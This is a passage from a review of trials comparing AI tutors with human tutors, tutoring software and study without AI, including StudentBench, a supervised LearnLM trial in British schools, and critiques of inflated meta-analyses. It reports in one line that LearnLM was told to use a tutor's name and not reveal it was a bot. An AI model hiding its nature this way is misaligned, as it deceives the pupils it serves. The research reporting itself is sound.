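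Human tutors reliably catch errors and give hints, and step-by-step software does this too. VanLehn's explanation is that learning rises as interaction becomes more frequent, until there is interaction at every step, and then levels off. In seven physics experiments, human tutors, dialogue software and step-by-step software produced similar gains. The human tutors did better than the step-by-step software only when beginners used material written for students who had already taken physics.

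However, these experiments leave out one of the human tutor's main advantages. VanLehn notes that students almost always do the work in laboratory studies but often drift off task in classrooms, and that human tutors are especially good at keeping students engaged. Software that matches a human tutor in a short laboratory study could therefore fall well behind over a school year.

### What happened on broad tests

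In 2016, Kulik and Fletcher pooled 50 evaluations of intelligent tutoring systems and found a median effect of 0.66 SD. They put the effect of human tutoring at about 0.4 SD and concluded that developers had already matched human tutors. That conclusion depends on which tests the studies used. The table compares their results with the 1982 review of human tutoring by Cohen, Kulik and Kulik.

| | Locally made or narrow tests (SD) | Standardized tests (SD) | All studies (SD) |
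|---|---|---|---|
| Human tutoring, mostly by other students | 0.84 | 0.27 | 0.40 |
| Intelligent tutoring systems | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.66 |

Human tutoring has larger effects than software on both locally made and standardized tests. Software comes out ahead overall only because 38 of its 50 evaluations relied entirely on locally made tests, where effects are larger. The comparison is rough, since only nine software evaluations relied entirely on standardized tests, but it leaves little evidence that software had overtaken human tutors.

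Kulik and Fletcher defend local tests because multiple-choice standardized tests, they argue, don't measure the problem-solving that the software teaches. An early version of Cognitive Tutor raised scores by 0.99 SD on problem-solving tests and 0.36 SD on standardized ones, and the larger gain may well reflect real skill. But question C requires a broad test, and the average effect was only 0.10 SD in the eight studies of school mathematics that used only standardized tests.

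The two largest effects in the review, 1.97 and 3.18 SD, came from the Digital Tutor, which the US defence research agency DARPA developed to train Navy computer technicians. Training with it took about half as long as the classroom course. These results are better evidence than Bloom's that teaching can produce gains of 2 SD, but the two trials had only 40 and 24 participants and tested the skills of one job. Neither trial would come close to settling question D.

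### Large trials in schools

The biggest test of an intelligent tutoring system was a trial of Cognitive Tutor Algebra I by John Pane and colleagues, published in 2014. It covered nearly 10,000 students in its first year and about 10,000 more in its second. Kulik and Fletcher report an effect of −0.06 SD in the first year, which was not statistically significant, and a statistically significant effect of 0.20 SD in the second.

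They attribute the difference to teachers' experience with the software, and their average includes only the second year. An earlier study of a geometry tutor makes this explanation plausible. Students of a teacher who knew the software gained 0.96 SD, while students of two newcomers did 0.23 SD worse than the comparison group. The newcomers treated the software as a replacement and graded papers while students worked, whereas the experienced teacher walked around helping those who were stuck. Still, that evidence comes from only three teachers, and du Boulay (2016) notes that Pane's trial did not strongly control how classrooms used the software. A school system adopting a new product also has to go through the first year, and the simple average of Pane's two years is 0.07 SD.

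ASSISTments is a simpler program that gives students immediate feedback on their mathematics homework and sends their teachers a report on their errors. In a trial by Jeremy Roschelle and colleagues (2016) in 43 Maine schools, ASSISTments raised seventh graders' scores on a standardized test by 0.18 SD. The pandemic disrupted a replication in 63 North Carolina schools, but the study still found a gain, though a smaller one, on the state test a year later.

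Both programmes fit the wider record. Oreopoulos and Low put the usual effect of mathematics practice software at 0.05 to 0.20 SD in field experiments, with larger effects where it replaces especially weak teaching. A forecast for schools based on VanLehn's 0.76 SD would have been about 4 to 15 times too high. When a short experiment finds that an AI tutor equalled human tutors, forecasters have reason for caution, because researchers reported nearly the same thing about tutoring software in 2011.

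AI tutors still have a chance on question C because the human benchmark is low too. Kulik and Fletcher list ten Cognitive Tutor results on standardized tests, ranging from −0.19 to 0.40 SD, and six of them are above the 0.075 SD that an AI tutor would need. Several of those studies were small, and one of the six is Pane's better year, so the true success rate is probably lower. But an AI tutor only as good as the older software would have a reasonable chance of reaching 0.075 SD, though the estimate might not be as precise as C requires.

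### Whether conversation makes AI tutors different

The base rate is a poor guide if AI tutors are fundamentally different from earlier tutoring software. *The Path to Conversational AI Tutors* (Vanacore, Closser et al., 2026) argues that most earlier systems were in effect interactive problem sets, while a conversational tutor can respond to a student's own thoughts and questions. It can also ask the student to explain her reasoning and let her do more of the thinking. Earlier dialogue systems such as AutoTutor were expensive to write and could discuss only a limited range of topics.

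Language models should improve most on older tutoring software where a good answer is hard to specify in advance. *Intelligent tutoring systems (ITS) for online learning* (VanLehn, 2012) compares two essay topics. The older software could coach an essay on why the sky is blue, because experts can list the points a good answer needs. For an essay on why the blues are popular, it could help only with mechanics such as grammar, because nobody can anticipate the argument. A language model can discuss either essay. But school algebra is more like the sky essay, so conversation may add less in mathematics than in other subjects.

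The direct evidence on whether dialogue helps is discouraging but weak. Andes, a physics tutor, responded to conceptual errors with a short written explanation. Researchers built a version that taught the same content through questions and answers. The first study favoured dialogue but did not control the content properly. In three later studies, with 26, 21 and 12 students, the dialogue version did no better. With so few students, even an advantage of 0.5 SD would probably have gone undetected. Across VanLehn's 11 comparisons, dialogue software was 0.16 SD ahead of step-by-step software, though none of the differences was statistically significant. The low figure of 0.40 SD for dialogue software against no tutoring is weak evidence against dialogue, because Kulik and Fletcher trace it to comparison groups that studied material taken from the software itself. They found that dialogue and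 step-by-step software did equally well against ordinary teaching.

All of those dialogues followed scripts. The tutor's choices during a dialogue may matter more than the use of dialogue itself. In another of VanLehn's examples, a physics tutor used data from earlier students to learn when to ask for the next step and when to explain it. Its students finished 0.84 SD ahead of students whose tutor had made those choices at random. VanLehn et al. (2007) also cite several studies in which students who wrote more per turn learned more, but this may be because stronger students write more.

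Vanacore and colleagues acknowledge that conversational AI tutors have had very few extensive evaluations. Older tutoring software also produced better results than no tutor, so the same finding for AI tutors would not show that they are a new class. A better trial would randomly assign students to an AI tutor or pre-written hints, give both groups the same exercises for the same time, and test everyone at the end of the year with a broad, unaided test. Detecting an advantage of 0.10 SD with 80% power would require about 1,570 students per group if researchers assigned them individually. Repeated effects well above 0.20 SD in large school trials would also be strong evidence of a new class, since practice software has rarely produced effects that large.

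## Trials that compare AI tutors with human tutors

In the short experiments in VanLehn's review, students taught by human tutors scored about 0.2 SD higher than students using the best earlier software. The closest comparison for AI tutors is *StudentBench*, in which language models and expert human tutors produced similar gains after an hour of teaching. Few other studies compare the two directly. In the main one with schoolchildren, human experts checked every AI message.

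### How StudentBench worked

Northcutt and colleagues ran the study over two months in summer 2026, using material for the GRE, an American exam for entry to graduate school. Each session had four steps:

1. The student took a 27-question test, either quantitative or verbal.
2. The student spent about five minutes reviewing their mistakes.
3. For one hour, the student worked with an AI tutor, worked with a human tutor or watched videos unrelated to the GRE. Researchers assigned these at random.
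4. The student took a second 27-question test without help. The questions were new but matched the first test in topic, format and difficulty.

Former GRE question writers helped produce both tests. Some students took the tests in reverse order, so that higher scores on an easier second test would not be mistaken for learning.

The analysis covers 2,469 sessions with 2,383 people, 86 of whom took part in both sections. AI tutors taught 2,139 of the sessions, human tutors taught 140, and the other 190 were video sessions. The 13 AI tutors in each section taught by text chat, while the human tutors taught by video call and could share their screens. The human tutors had either written GRE questions for a testing company or tutored for the exam for at least five years, so they were far more expert than the undergraduates in Anania's and Burke's experiments.

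Although the total was 2,383, only 140 sessions were with human tutors, so the comparison is about as precise as a trial with 263 students in each group.

### What StudentBench found

The gains in this table are in percentage points on the second test, relative to students who watched videos. Seven points is about two more right answers out of 27.

| | Quantitative | Verbal | Both sections |
|---|---|---|---|
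| Gain with a human tutor | 6.27 | 7.52 | 7.04 |
| Gain with an AI tutor | 6.86 | 5.47 | 6.15 |
| AI gain as a share of human gain | 109% | 73% | 87% |
| AI minus human (90% interval) | 0.88 (−1.80 to 3.56) | −2.19 (−4.31 to −0.07) | −0.58 (−2.18 to 1.03) |
| Margin (0.25 SD of gains) | 4.14 | 3.89 | 4.09 |
| Equivalent? | Yes | Not shown | Yes |

(The fourth row comes from a slightly different calculation, so it doesn't exactly equal the difference between the first two.)

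AI and human tutors were equivalent overall and in the quantitative section. In the verbal section, the whole interval for the difference between them was below zero, which suggests that human tutors were better. But the difference in results between the two sections could be due to chance, so it's too early to conclude that AI tutors are good at teaching mathematics and worse at teaching reading.

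The verbal result also depends on which standard deviation is used to set the margin. Students' starting verbal scores had an SD of about 19 points, so a margin of 0.25 SD of scores, rather than of gains, would be about 4.9 points, and the verbal interval would fit inside it. With either SD, the AI tutors narrowly miss question A's three-quarters rule, at 73% of the human tutors' gain.

The overall margin of 4.09 points is generous, at 58% of the human tutors' estimated gain of 7.04 points, but the AI tutors did better than they needed to. At the bottom of the 90% interval, they would still have delivered about 69% of the human gain. That figure assumes the 7.04-point estimate is right, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 3.88 to 10.20.

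### Nine human tutors in each section

Only nine human tutors taught in each section, and some saw one student while others saw as many as 17 (quantitative) or 21 (verbal). This is why the results include a figure of 1.59 degrees of freedom (roughly the number of independent pieces of information behind a margin of error). A study with 140 human sessions would normally have far more than two.

The figure is so low because Northcutt and colleagues put any sessions that shared a human tutor or a student in the same cluster. People who took part twice linked one tutor's students to another's. The 140 human sessions formed seven clusters, one of which contained 102 sessions.

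With 1.59 degrees of freedom, a 90% interval has to extend about 3.5 standard errors on each side of the estimate instead of the usual 1.645. The published interval already includes this adjustment. It is still narrow because the estimated standard error was only about 0.46 points, and a standard error is hard to estimate reliably from seven very unequal clusters.

A rough calculation that treats every session as independent gives a standard error of about 1.3 points and a 90% interval of −2.7 to 1.5, still inside the equivalence margin. If differences between human tutors explained 15% of the variation in students' gains, the interval would extend down to about −4, almost to the edge of the margin. The overall finding of equivalence therefore holds unless human tutors differed a great deal in effectiveness.

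Northcutt and colleagues' own checks mostly support the same conclusion. Leaving out everyone who took part twice raised the degrees of freedom to 7.44 and gave an interval of −1.62 to 1.52. Leaving out one human tutor at a time didn't change the conclusion either.

One check failed to show equivalence in either section. It grouped students by human tutor and ignored starting scores. Leaving those out put the AI tutors at a disadvantage, because the students with human tutors had started about five points lower, and students who start lower tend to gain more. But the gap in starting scores is slightly worrying. Northcutt and colleagues attribute it to chance, yet it appeared in both sections. In the verbal section, 57 of the 79 human-tutored students also took the two tests in the same order, when about half should have. Chance rarely produces imbalances this large. The main analysis adjusts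 for starting scores and test order, but it can't adjust for differences that nobody measured.

### What an hour with paid adults can show

The participants were adults with a median age of 21, and they received $50 regardless of their scores. People who are paid to stay for an hour usually do, so the payment removed one of a human tutor's main advantages, which is keeping a reluctant student working.

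The researchers also excluded 186 AI sessions, mainly because the student participated too little, for example by sending fewer than three messages. Restoring 184 of those sessions shifted the difference slightly in the AI tutors' favour, from −0.58 to −0.43 points, so the exclusions do not appear to have inflated the AI tutors' results.

Students took the second test right after the hour, so the results don't show what they remembered a month later. Northcutt and colleagues argue that models change so quickly that long studies may be out of date before they are published. That is a fair reason to publish the immediate results first, but question B remains open.

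A more serious gap is that no group spent the hour practising GRE questions alone. If solo practice would have added 5 points, the human tutors would have contributed only about 2 points beyond that and the AI tutors about 1, and a margin of 4.09 would be far too wide to compare them. In the quantitative section, students who got ten more practice problems right gained 5.6 points more on the test. This is consistent with practice having produced much of the improvement, but quick learners also get more problems right.

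AI tutors asked the student to try a problem within their first five messages in 59% to 98% of sessions, depending on the model, compared with 10% for human tutors. Message counts are hard to compare between speech and typing, so the study is best read as a test of two complete services, video lessons with an expert and text chat with a model.

Northcutt and colleagues also make stronger claims about individual models, but these claims are much less reliable than the pooled comparison. They tested 12 AI tutors separately against the same 140 human sessions, and six passed the equivalence test. They did not correct for running 12 tests. The cheapest model passed with a p-value of 0.044, which a standard correction would raise to at least 0.3. They also report that the best AI tutor beat the human average in five of seven topics. But if 13 tutors were equally good, the highest score would still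 typically be about 1.7 standard errors above their shared average by chance alone.

Handshake AI funded the study and recruited participants through its parent company's careers platform for students. An AI company benefits from a striking result about AI. But the researchers released their data and code and published the check that failed, so outsiders can test the main result.

### The LearnLM trial in British schools

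The trial in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* took place in ordinary mathematics lessons in five British secondary schools in May and June 2025. Only 74 of the 165 pupils, who were aged 13 to 15, were in the tutoring group. The other 91 got pre-written hints.

When a pupil in the tutoring group answered the first question on a topic wrongly, Eedi's platform opened a chat and randomly assigned the pupil either a human tutor or LearnLM, a Google model trained for teaching. A human tutor checked LearnLM's messages. The same pupil could have a human tutor for one mistake and LearnLM for the next. Comparing pupils partly with themselves makes good use of a small sample, but it can't show the effect of working with one kind of tutor for a whole term.

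| Result | Pre-written hint | Human tutor | LearnLM, supervised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected the original mistake | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Got any later question on the topic right | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| Got the first question on the next topic right | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

The last row is the best measure of learning, because pupils answered a new question without first getting help on it. LearnLM's advantage was 5.5 percentage points, with a 95% credible interval (the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval) of −1.4 to 12.4. The researchers estimated a 93.6% probability that supervised LearnLM was better. The advantage is about 0.13 SD under a common conversion, and the interval's lower limit is about −0.03 SD. The trial therefore gives good evidence that supervised LearnLM was not much worse than a human tutor, and weaker evidence that it was better.

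That result covers only pupils who went on to the next topic the same day, which happened after about 75% of sessions with a human tutor and 70% of those with LearnLM. The gap may be chance, but if LearnLM discouraged some struggling pupils from continuing, leaving them out would make it look better than it was. The result also relies on a single multiple-choice question answered the same day, which is a very short test.

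The supervisors matter even more to a forecast. They were experienced, qualified teachers, and they changed or rewrote about a quarter of LearnLM's drafts. Very few changes corrected facts, since a later check found only five factual errors in 3,617 drafts. About 44% of the changes adjusted the pace, usually to let a pupil move on. Tutors said pupils got frustrated when LearnLM kept questioning them after they had reached the answer. Another 20% or so of the changes adjusted the tone.

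An AI tutor working alone would have sent those messages unchanged, and some pupils might have given up. Vanacore and colleagues take the edits as a sign that even specially trained models may not reliably judge what a student needs without human oversight. But many edits were tiny, such as deleting an emoji, and we can't tell how much the supervisors added because no group used LearnLM without them.

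The pupils also didn't know which kind of session they were in. LearnLM was instructed to use a tutor's name and not to reveal that it was a bot. Pupils may try harder when they think a person is waiting for their reply, so an openly labelled AI tutor could do worse even if it sent identical messages.

### AI can also improve human tutors

Tutor CoPilot suggests replies to a human tutor during a live chat, and the tutor can use, edit or ignore them. Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Tutor CoPilot*, gave 388 randomly chosen tutors access to the tool and compared them with 395 without it. The tutors taught mathematics to 1,013 American students in grades 3 to 6 over about seven weeks in spring 2024.

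Students had to pass a short quiz to complete each topic. They passed in 66% of sessions when their tutor had access to the tool and 62% when the tutor did not. Among the lowest-rated tutors, the pass rate was 65% with access and 56% without, while highly rated tutors gained little. The review *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, 2026) similarly concludes that such support can be especially useful to less experienced tutors.

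The trial found no significant gain on the end-of-year mathematics test, its original main outcome. Wang and colleagues made the quiz results the main outcome instead because students kept switching between tutors with and without the tool, so hardly any students had enough exposure to it to affect their scores on a yearly test. They estimate that a full year with the tool might add 0.024 SD.

If that estimate is right, giving the tool to every human tutor would raise question C's benchmark from 0.10 to about 0.12 SD, and the minimum estimate for an AI tutor from 0.075 to about 0.09. The change is small, but later tools may add more. The organizers of questions A and B should state whether the human tutors may use AI, because an AI tutor could improve every year and still not match a human tutor who uses the same model.

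### Other comparisons

A newer study was less favourable to AI tutors than *StudentBench*. Cambridge University Press & Assessment's *AI mathematics tutors weaker than human counterparts* (1 December 2026) reported that AI mathematics teaching was fast and largely accurate, but less effective than one-to-one human tuition. Tes' *AI tutors 'less effective' than humans for teaching maths* (2026) reports that one AI tool struggled to give students high-quality feedback.

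How much this study should change a forecast depends on what the researchers measured. If they randomly assigned school pupils and tested them without help, the study would be closer to question A than *StudentBench* is. If they mainly rated the quality of the feedback, it would be much weaker evidence about learning. In *StudentBench*, some models whose lesson plans were marked down by expert tutors still produced gains similar to those of human tutors.

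Several other comparisons also do not measure learning gains. In *Educators' Perceptions of Large Language Models as Tutors* (2025), for example, people read tutoring text without knowing whether a human or an AI had written it, and chose the better tutor on a set of qualities. Other researchers have compared written hints rather than live tutoring. Vanacore and colleagues cite two studies in which AI-written mathematics hints helped students as much as human-written ones. One of these studies used GPT-3.5, which is now very old, and experts first discarded 25% to 47% of its hints, depending on the topic.

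Good evidence on children is scarce in general. In a collection of more than 800 papers as of October 2025, Fesler and colleagues found only 20 with strong evidence of cause and effect. None was a high-quality study of students in American schools.

### What this means for questions A, B and C

**Question A** covers students aged 11 to 18 learning mathematics and counts only results published from 2027, so none of these trials can settle it. But *StudentBench*'s quantitative section used almost the same design, and its AI tutors would have met both of A's main requirements. The LearnLM trial suggests that a model's explanations can also work for 13- to 15-year-olds, at least when a teacher controls the pace. If someone runs a large enough trial with schoolchildren, AI tutors are more likely than not to pass. The main risk is that unpaid teenagers may stop trying sooner with software than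 with a person, though this matters less in one supervised hour than over a year.

Even if AI tutors are as good as human tutors, a trial could still produce a No by chance. Suppose both kinds of tutor really add 0.3 SD, about what human tutors added in *StudentBench*'s quantitative section. In a trial with 200 students in each of the three groups, there would be about a one-in-five chance that the measured gain from AI tutors was less than three quarters of the measured gain from human tutors. Adjusting for starting scores would reduce that chance to roughly one in eight.

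**Question B** needs the same comparison with at least ten hours of teaching and a test three months later. No such trial of an AI tutor appears to have been published by early December 2026. Of the 88 studies of AI tutors that Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026) examined in *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?*, only 34 measured any later result for the learner, such as success on a task. Evidence on delayed tests was rarer still. A forecaster therefore has to assume that gains from AI and human tutors fade at similar rates, which nobody has tested.

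**Question C** depends on whether students keep using the tutor, which a paid one-hour session can't measure. No trial appears to have randomly assigned students to a full school year of either AI or human tutoring, so the available comparisons are indirect. For example, Asher and colleagues compare Khanmigo's effect of 0.06 to 0.08 SD a year with an average of 0.32 SD across 36 studies of human tutoring, and conclude that the AI tutor falls far short. Khanmigo's effect is much closer to the 0.10 SD benchmark for large human tutoring programmes.

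## Short experiments that compare studying with and without AI

Most experiments on AI and learning involve no human tutors and instead test whether students learn more when they study with AI than without it. The most useful average comes from *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), which pooled 14 randomized experiments and found a gain of 0.19 SD on unaided tests. Individual results range from clear losses to gains of more than 0.8 SD, partly because some students use AI to learn the material and others use it to get the work done.

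### A purpose-built physics tutor at Harvard

*AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (Kestin, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared an AI tutor with classes in an introductory physics course in autumn 2023. The 194 students covered surface tension one week and fluid flow the next. In the first week, half attended a 75-minute class while the others worked through the same material at home with the tutor. The groups swapped in the second week.

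The classes were a demanding comparison because students solved problems in groups while experienced instructors gave feedback. According to KQED, Kestin gave the tutor the same activities and feedback notes he planned to use in class. The tutor ran on GPT-4, with instructions to give hints one step at a time and make students try a problem before seeing the answer. Writing those instructions took several months.

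With the tutor, the typical score rose from 2.75 to 4.5 out of 5, about twice the gain in class, and students spent less time on the lesson. This gap is hard to express in SDs because students who scored the maximum of 5 might have done better on a harder test, so a difference in averages understates the gain. Kestin and colleagues therefore used quantile regression, which compares students at the same rank in each group, such as the two median students. The gap can differ by rank, and they reported an effect of 0.73 to 1.3 SD.

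Each student had only one lesson with the tutor, then took a short test on it. Scores were about 0.9 points out of 5, or 18 percentage points, higher with the tutor than in class. If a final exam covered 24 lessons equally and students kept all of that advantage until then, one lesson with the tutor would raise their exam scores by 18 ÷ 24, or less than one percentage point. Raising them by 18 points would take 24 lessons as good as the first, each with its own carefully prepared notes, and students would have to keep using the tutor after the novelty wore off. Harvard physics students are also more likely than most 13-year-olds to finish a lesson alone at home. Kestin told KQED that the tutor should not replace teaching in person.

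### An ordinary chatbot and a hint-giving tutor in Turkey

*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, reports an experiment with 839 students in Turkish high school mathematics classes. The researchers randomly assigned classes to practise with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, with a version that gave hints designed by teachers, or without AI. All the students then took an exam without help. The table compares each AI group with the students who had no AI, using Contractor and Reyes's conversion of the exam results into standard deviations.

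| | Practice problems, with AI | Exam, without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% better | −0.19 SD |
| Hint-giving version | 127% better | −0.01 SD |

The loss of 0.19 SD is about five percentage points on the exam. The most likely explanation is that students with the ordinary chatbot asked for answers and so got less practice at finding them. The hint-giving version avoided the loss, but students who used it learned no more than those with no AI, even though they had done more than twice as well during practice.

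### What students remembered after a week

Contractor and Reyes ran an experiment in spring 2025 with 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in the United States. Each student had 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on it. About half could use AI and had a ChatGPT account open, while the others could use only the web and the college library. Everyone then took a five-question test without help, and nearly everyone returned about a week later for a ten-question test and a second essay, also without help.

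On the first test, students offered ChatGPT scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the other group's 56.3%, an effect of 0.28 SD (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.53). A week later, they scored 3.9 points higher than the other group's 50.0%, an effect of 0.21 SD (−0.01 to 0.44). The lead shrank by nearly half in points but by only a quarter in SDs, because scores on the second, longer test were less spread out. These figures include everyone offered ChatGPT, about a third of whom didn't use it. For those who did, the effects were 0.41 SD on the first test and 0.30 SD on the second.

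The first result may be a little too high, because about 11% of the students with AI access later admitted using forbidden help on the first test, compared with 1% of the others. Excluding everyone who admitted this lowers the effect to 0.15 SD. The result after a week is more trustworthy, because nobody reported cheating on the second test and the proctors caught nobody, but it narrowly misses statistical significance.

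This is some of the little evidence on question B, whose benchmark assumes that half of a gain survives for three months. The Middlebury students may have lost half of their gain in a week, but the margins of error are wide enough that they may have lost none of it.

### Using AI to learn and using it to do the work

A research assistant read the ChatGPT logs from Middlebury and sorted the students by how they had used the chatbot. The effects below are relative to all students without AI.

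| Use of ChatGPT | Students | First test (SD) | A week later (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining ideas or commenting on the student's own writing | 46 | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| Both explaining and writing | 20 | 0.58 | 0.28 |
| Writing for the student | 7 | 0.29 | −0.24 |

The students who had ChatGPT write for them scored 1.5 SD above students without AI on their first essay, but slightly below them on the second, which they wrote alone. Contractor and Reyes suggest that writing an essay normally gives students a reason to read and think, and that having ChatGPT write it removes that reason. The logs are consistent with this explanation, as these students spent about a third less time reading and searching than those who asked for explanations.

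But the lottery decided only who could use AI. Students chose how to use it, and only seven left all the writing to ChatGPT. Those seven had answered 43% of the questions correctly before they started, compared with 27% for the students who asked for explanations, so their good first result may partly reflect what they already knew. The 95% confidence interval for their later result is about −1.0 to 0.5 SD. A language model that sorted the same logs put 18 students in that group, so the count of seven is also debatable.

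Better evidence comes from experiments that randomly steer students towards one kind of use. Contractor and Reyes found six. In four of them, steering students towards learning raised later test scores by between 0.13 and 0.78 SD. In one of these, the Turkish experiment, the hint-giving version beat the ordinary chatbot by 0.18 SD on the exam. In one of the other two, a programming tutor with built-in guidance did no better than plain ChatGPT. In the other, written advice stopped some students from pasting in questions but didn't raise their exam scores. A well-designed AI tutor can probably prevent much of the harm, but only while students use it, and they can usually switch to an ordinary chatbot easily.

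### How large the losses might be

In *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026) followed 26,811 students in China in grades 7 to 12 for 30 months. They compared changes in scores after students started using AI with changes among students who had not yet started. Homework scores rose by 18% and homework took 30% less time, but scores on monthly closed-book exams fell by 20% within six months. Scores fell by 18% on high school entrance exams and 24% on college entrance exams.

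The World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital* reports a 1.4 SD fall in monthly exam scores. That would take an average student to about the 8th percentile, and it's roughly seven times the loss in Turkey. It's hard to believe that AI alone caused a fall this large, even though months of daily homework could do more damage than a few practice sessions. As The Decoder's *A 26,000-student study shows AI's hidden learning cost* explains, students reported their own AI use and chose when to start. A student who was losing interest in school might have turned to AI for that reason, and the method would then attribute the whole decline to AI. The World Bank also warns that outside events could have increased AI use and lowered scores at the same time.

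Consistent with the experiments, the losses were concentrated among students who finished their homework fastest. AI users who took as long as non-users scored about as well. We would expect this if AI was doing the homework, but students who had stopped trying would also finish quickly.

Losses also appear among adults. Contractor and Reyes cite an experiment by Shen and Tamkin (2026) in which software developers who used AI while learning an unfamiliar programming library did substantially worse on a later test without AI. By contrast, *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) reports gains of 0.26 to 0.32 SD on AI-free exams when instructors designed the AI activities for their own courses.

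### Why some reviews report effects near 0.9 SD

In May 2025, Jin Wang and Wenxiang Fan published a meta-analysis of 51 studies that put the effect of ChatGPT on learning performance at 0.87 SD. An earlier meta-analysis by Deng and colleagues found 0.70 SD across 62 studies. *Transforming Learning or Empty Promise?*, by Tang, Wang and colleagues, found 1.19 SD across 52. If these figures were right, a general-purpose chatbot would be more effective than most human tutoring programmes.

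The journal retracted Wang and Fan's paper on 22 April 2026. According to Government Technology's *Science Journal Retracts Oft-Cited Paper on Positive Impact of ChatGPT* (2026), the retraction notice cited "discrepancies in the meta-analysis", and readers had opened the paper 492,000 times. Forecasters will probably still see the 0.87 figure in work that cited it before the retraction.

Some of Wang and Fan's average effect of 0.87 SD came from errors. In *Substantial Errors Invalidate the Conclusion from Wang and Fan (2025) About ChatGPT*, Ingebrigtsen and Lukic found numerous mistakes in the data Wang and Fan took from the original studies. Plagiarism Today's *Study Claiming AI Helps Students Learn Retracted* (2026) reports that they also found Wang and Fan's own chart of results implied an average closer to 0.5 SD.

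The original studies had problems too. Lawson, Martella and colleagues (2026), in *Color Me Confounded*, checked the studies behind both Wang and Fan's review and Deng's. The two reviews shared 31 articles, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than it looks. Of the 20 articles that only Wang and Fan had used, Lawson and colleagues had to discard four: a duplicate, a retracted article, one with no proper comparison group and one that was itself a meta-analysis.

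Many of the remaining comparisons were unfair or too vague to judge. For example, if students with ChatGPT can look things up while the others get no help, a higher score may show only that help is useful. In some studies, students could use ChatGPT during the final test. In *ChatGPT in education*, Weidlich, Gašević and colleagues (2025) checked whether some of Deng's studies clearly described how students used ChatGPT, clearly described what the comparison group did, and used a valid measure of learning. Only a small minority met all three criteria.

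Wang and Fan's studies were also mostly very small. In 33 of the 51, fewer than 35 students used ChatGPT, so publication bias could have inflated the average considerably. *Adjusting for Publication Bias Reveals No Evidence for the Effect of ChatGPT* reanalysed the same data and found no evidence of a benefit after correcting for that bias.

The same problem affects the wider literature. Bartoš and colleagues, in *Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Learning*, collected 1,840 effects from 67 meta-analyses of AI in education. Correcting for publication bias cut the average effect by about two thirds, to 0.196 SD. The prediction interval ran from −1.5 to 1.9, which is so wide that it is almost useless for predicting the next study's result. The corrected average is close to Contractor and Reyes's 0.19 but is weak support for it, because it includes older kinds of AI and many poor studies.

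### A stricter average and its spread

Contractor and Reyes excluded most of these faults in advance. To enter their pool, a study had to meet seven criteria:

- Researchers assigned students to AI or no AI at random.
- The effect was in SDs, or the published figures allowed a conversion.
- The study gave a margin of error, or enough information to work one out.
- Students took the final test without AI.
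- The comparison group had no AI and no special substitute, such as a human tutor or prepared hints.
- At least 50 people took part.
- They were students, rather than working professionals or general online volunteers.

The rule about substitutes excludes Kestin's experiment because its comparison group had active-learning classes. The 14 studies that qualified averaged 0.19 SD (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.29). That average does not include the Middlebury results. Where the table shows more than one figure, the study had several versions of the AI, several tests or several experiments.

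| Subject and students | Number of students | Effect (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, schools in Sierra Leone | 1,423 | 0.26 |
| Mathematics, Turkish high schools | 839 | −0.19 and −0.01 |
| English, Nigerian secondary schools | 759 | 0.21 and 0.24 |
| Esperanto, British university | 572 | −0.12 and 0.04 |
| Physics, Chinese high school | 349 | 0.03 to 0.21 |
| Economics, German university students | 334 | 0.13 and 0.34 |
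| Java programming, German university | 275 | −0.07 and −0.01 |
| Dental skills, Chinese university | 187 | 0.67 |
| Python programming, German university students | 176 | 0.25 and 0.42 |
| Orthopaedics, Chinese university | 110 | 0.40 |
| Construction engineering, undergraduates | 95 | 0.09 and 0.86 |
| Children's heart medicine, Chinese interns | 77 | −0.07 |
| Radiation biology, dental students in Cyprus | 70 | 0.52 |
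| Python programming, ages 10 to 17 | 69 | −0.05 and 0.41 |

Contractor and Reyes don't report how much the true effect varies between studies. A rough calculation from these results, with most margins of error estimated from sample sizes, reproduces the 0.19 average and gives a 95% prediction interval of about −0.2 to 0.6 SD. The true effect in a new experiment of this kind would therefore be positive about 85% of the time, and an effect of 0.87 SD would be very surprising.

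Even 0.19 may be too high. If we take the midpoint of each study's results, the seven studies with more than 250 students average about 0.09 SD and the seven smaller ones about 0.36 SD. Differences in subject and design could explain some of that gap, but publication bias also produces this pattern.

Reviews of single subjects have found both larger and smaller effects. *LLAMA LIMA* (2026), a meta-analysis of generative AI in mathematics that its researchers update every two months, found an average effect of 0.57 SD across 34 studies. Adjusting for publication bias lowers this to 0.50 SD, with a 95% credible interval from 0.00 to 0.72, so the benefit could be very small. Both mathematics experiments in the table found effects well below 0.50 SD. In programming, *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) found an average effect of only 0.14 SD, with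 an interval from −0.18 to 0.47.

A forecaster answering question C could start with 0.09 to 0.19 SD, the range between the estimates from the larger experiments and the full pool. Most of the tests mainly covered what students had just studied, so the effect on a broad test would probably be smaller. Halving the range to account for this gives about 0.05 to 0.10 SD. If the benchmark is 0.10 SD, the AI tutor's estimated effect would need to be at least 0.075 SD. These experiments therefore suggest an effect close to that threshold, provided students use the tutor for a whole year about as diligently as they did in the experiments.

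## School trials and how much students use the tutor

In most short experiments, a researcher sets aside time for students to use the AI and watches them. School trials show what happens over weeks or years of ordinary lessons. Their results for AI tutors range from almost no gain to about a quarter of a standard deviation (SD), partly because students used the tutors for very different amounts of time. Such trials were rare until recently. Fesler and colleagues had found 52 studies of AI in education with strong evidence of cause and effect by their November 2026 update, up from 20 in March. Five of the new ones took place in American schools.

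### Khanmigo in 18 Tennessee schools

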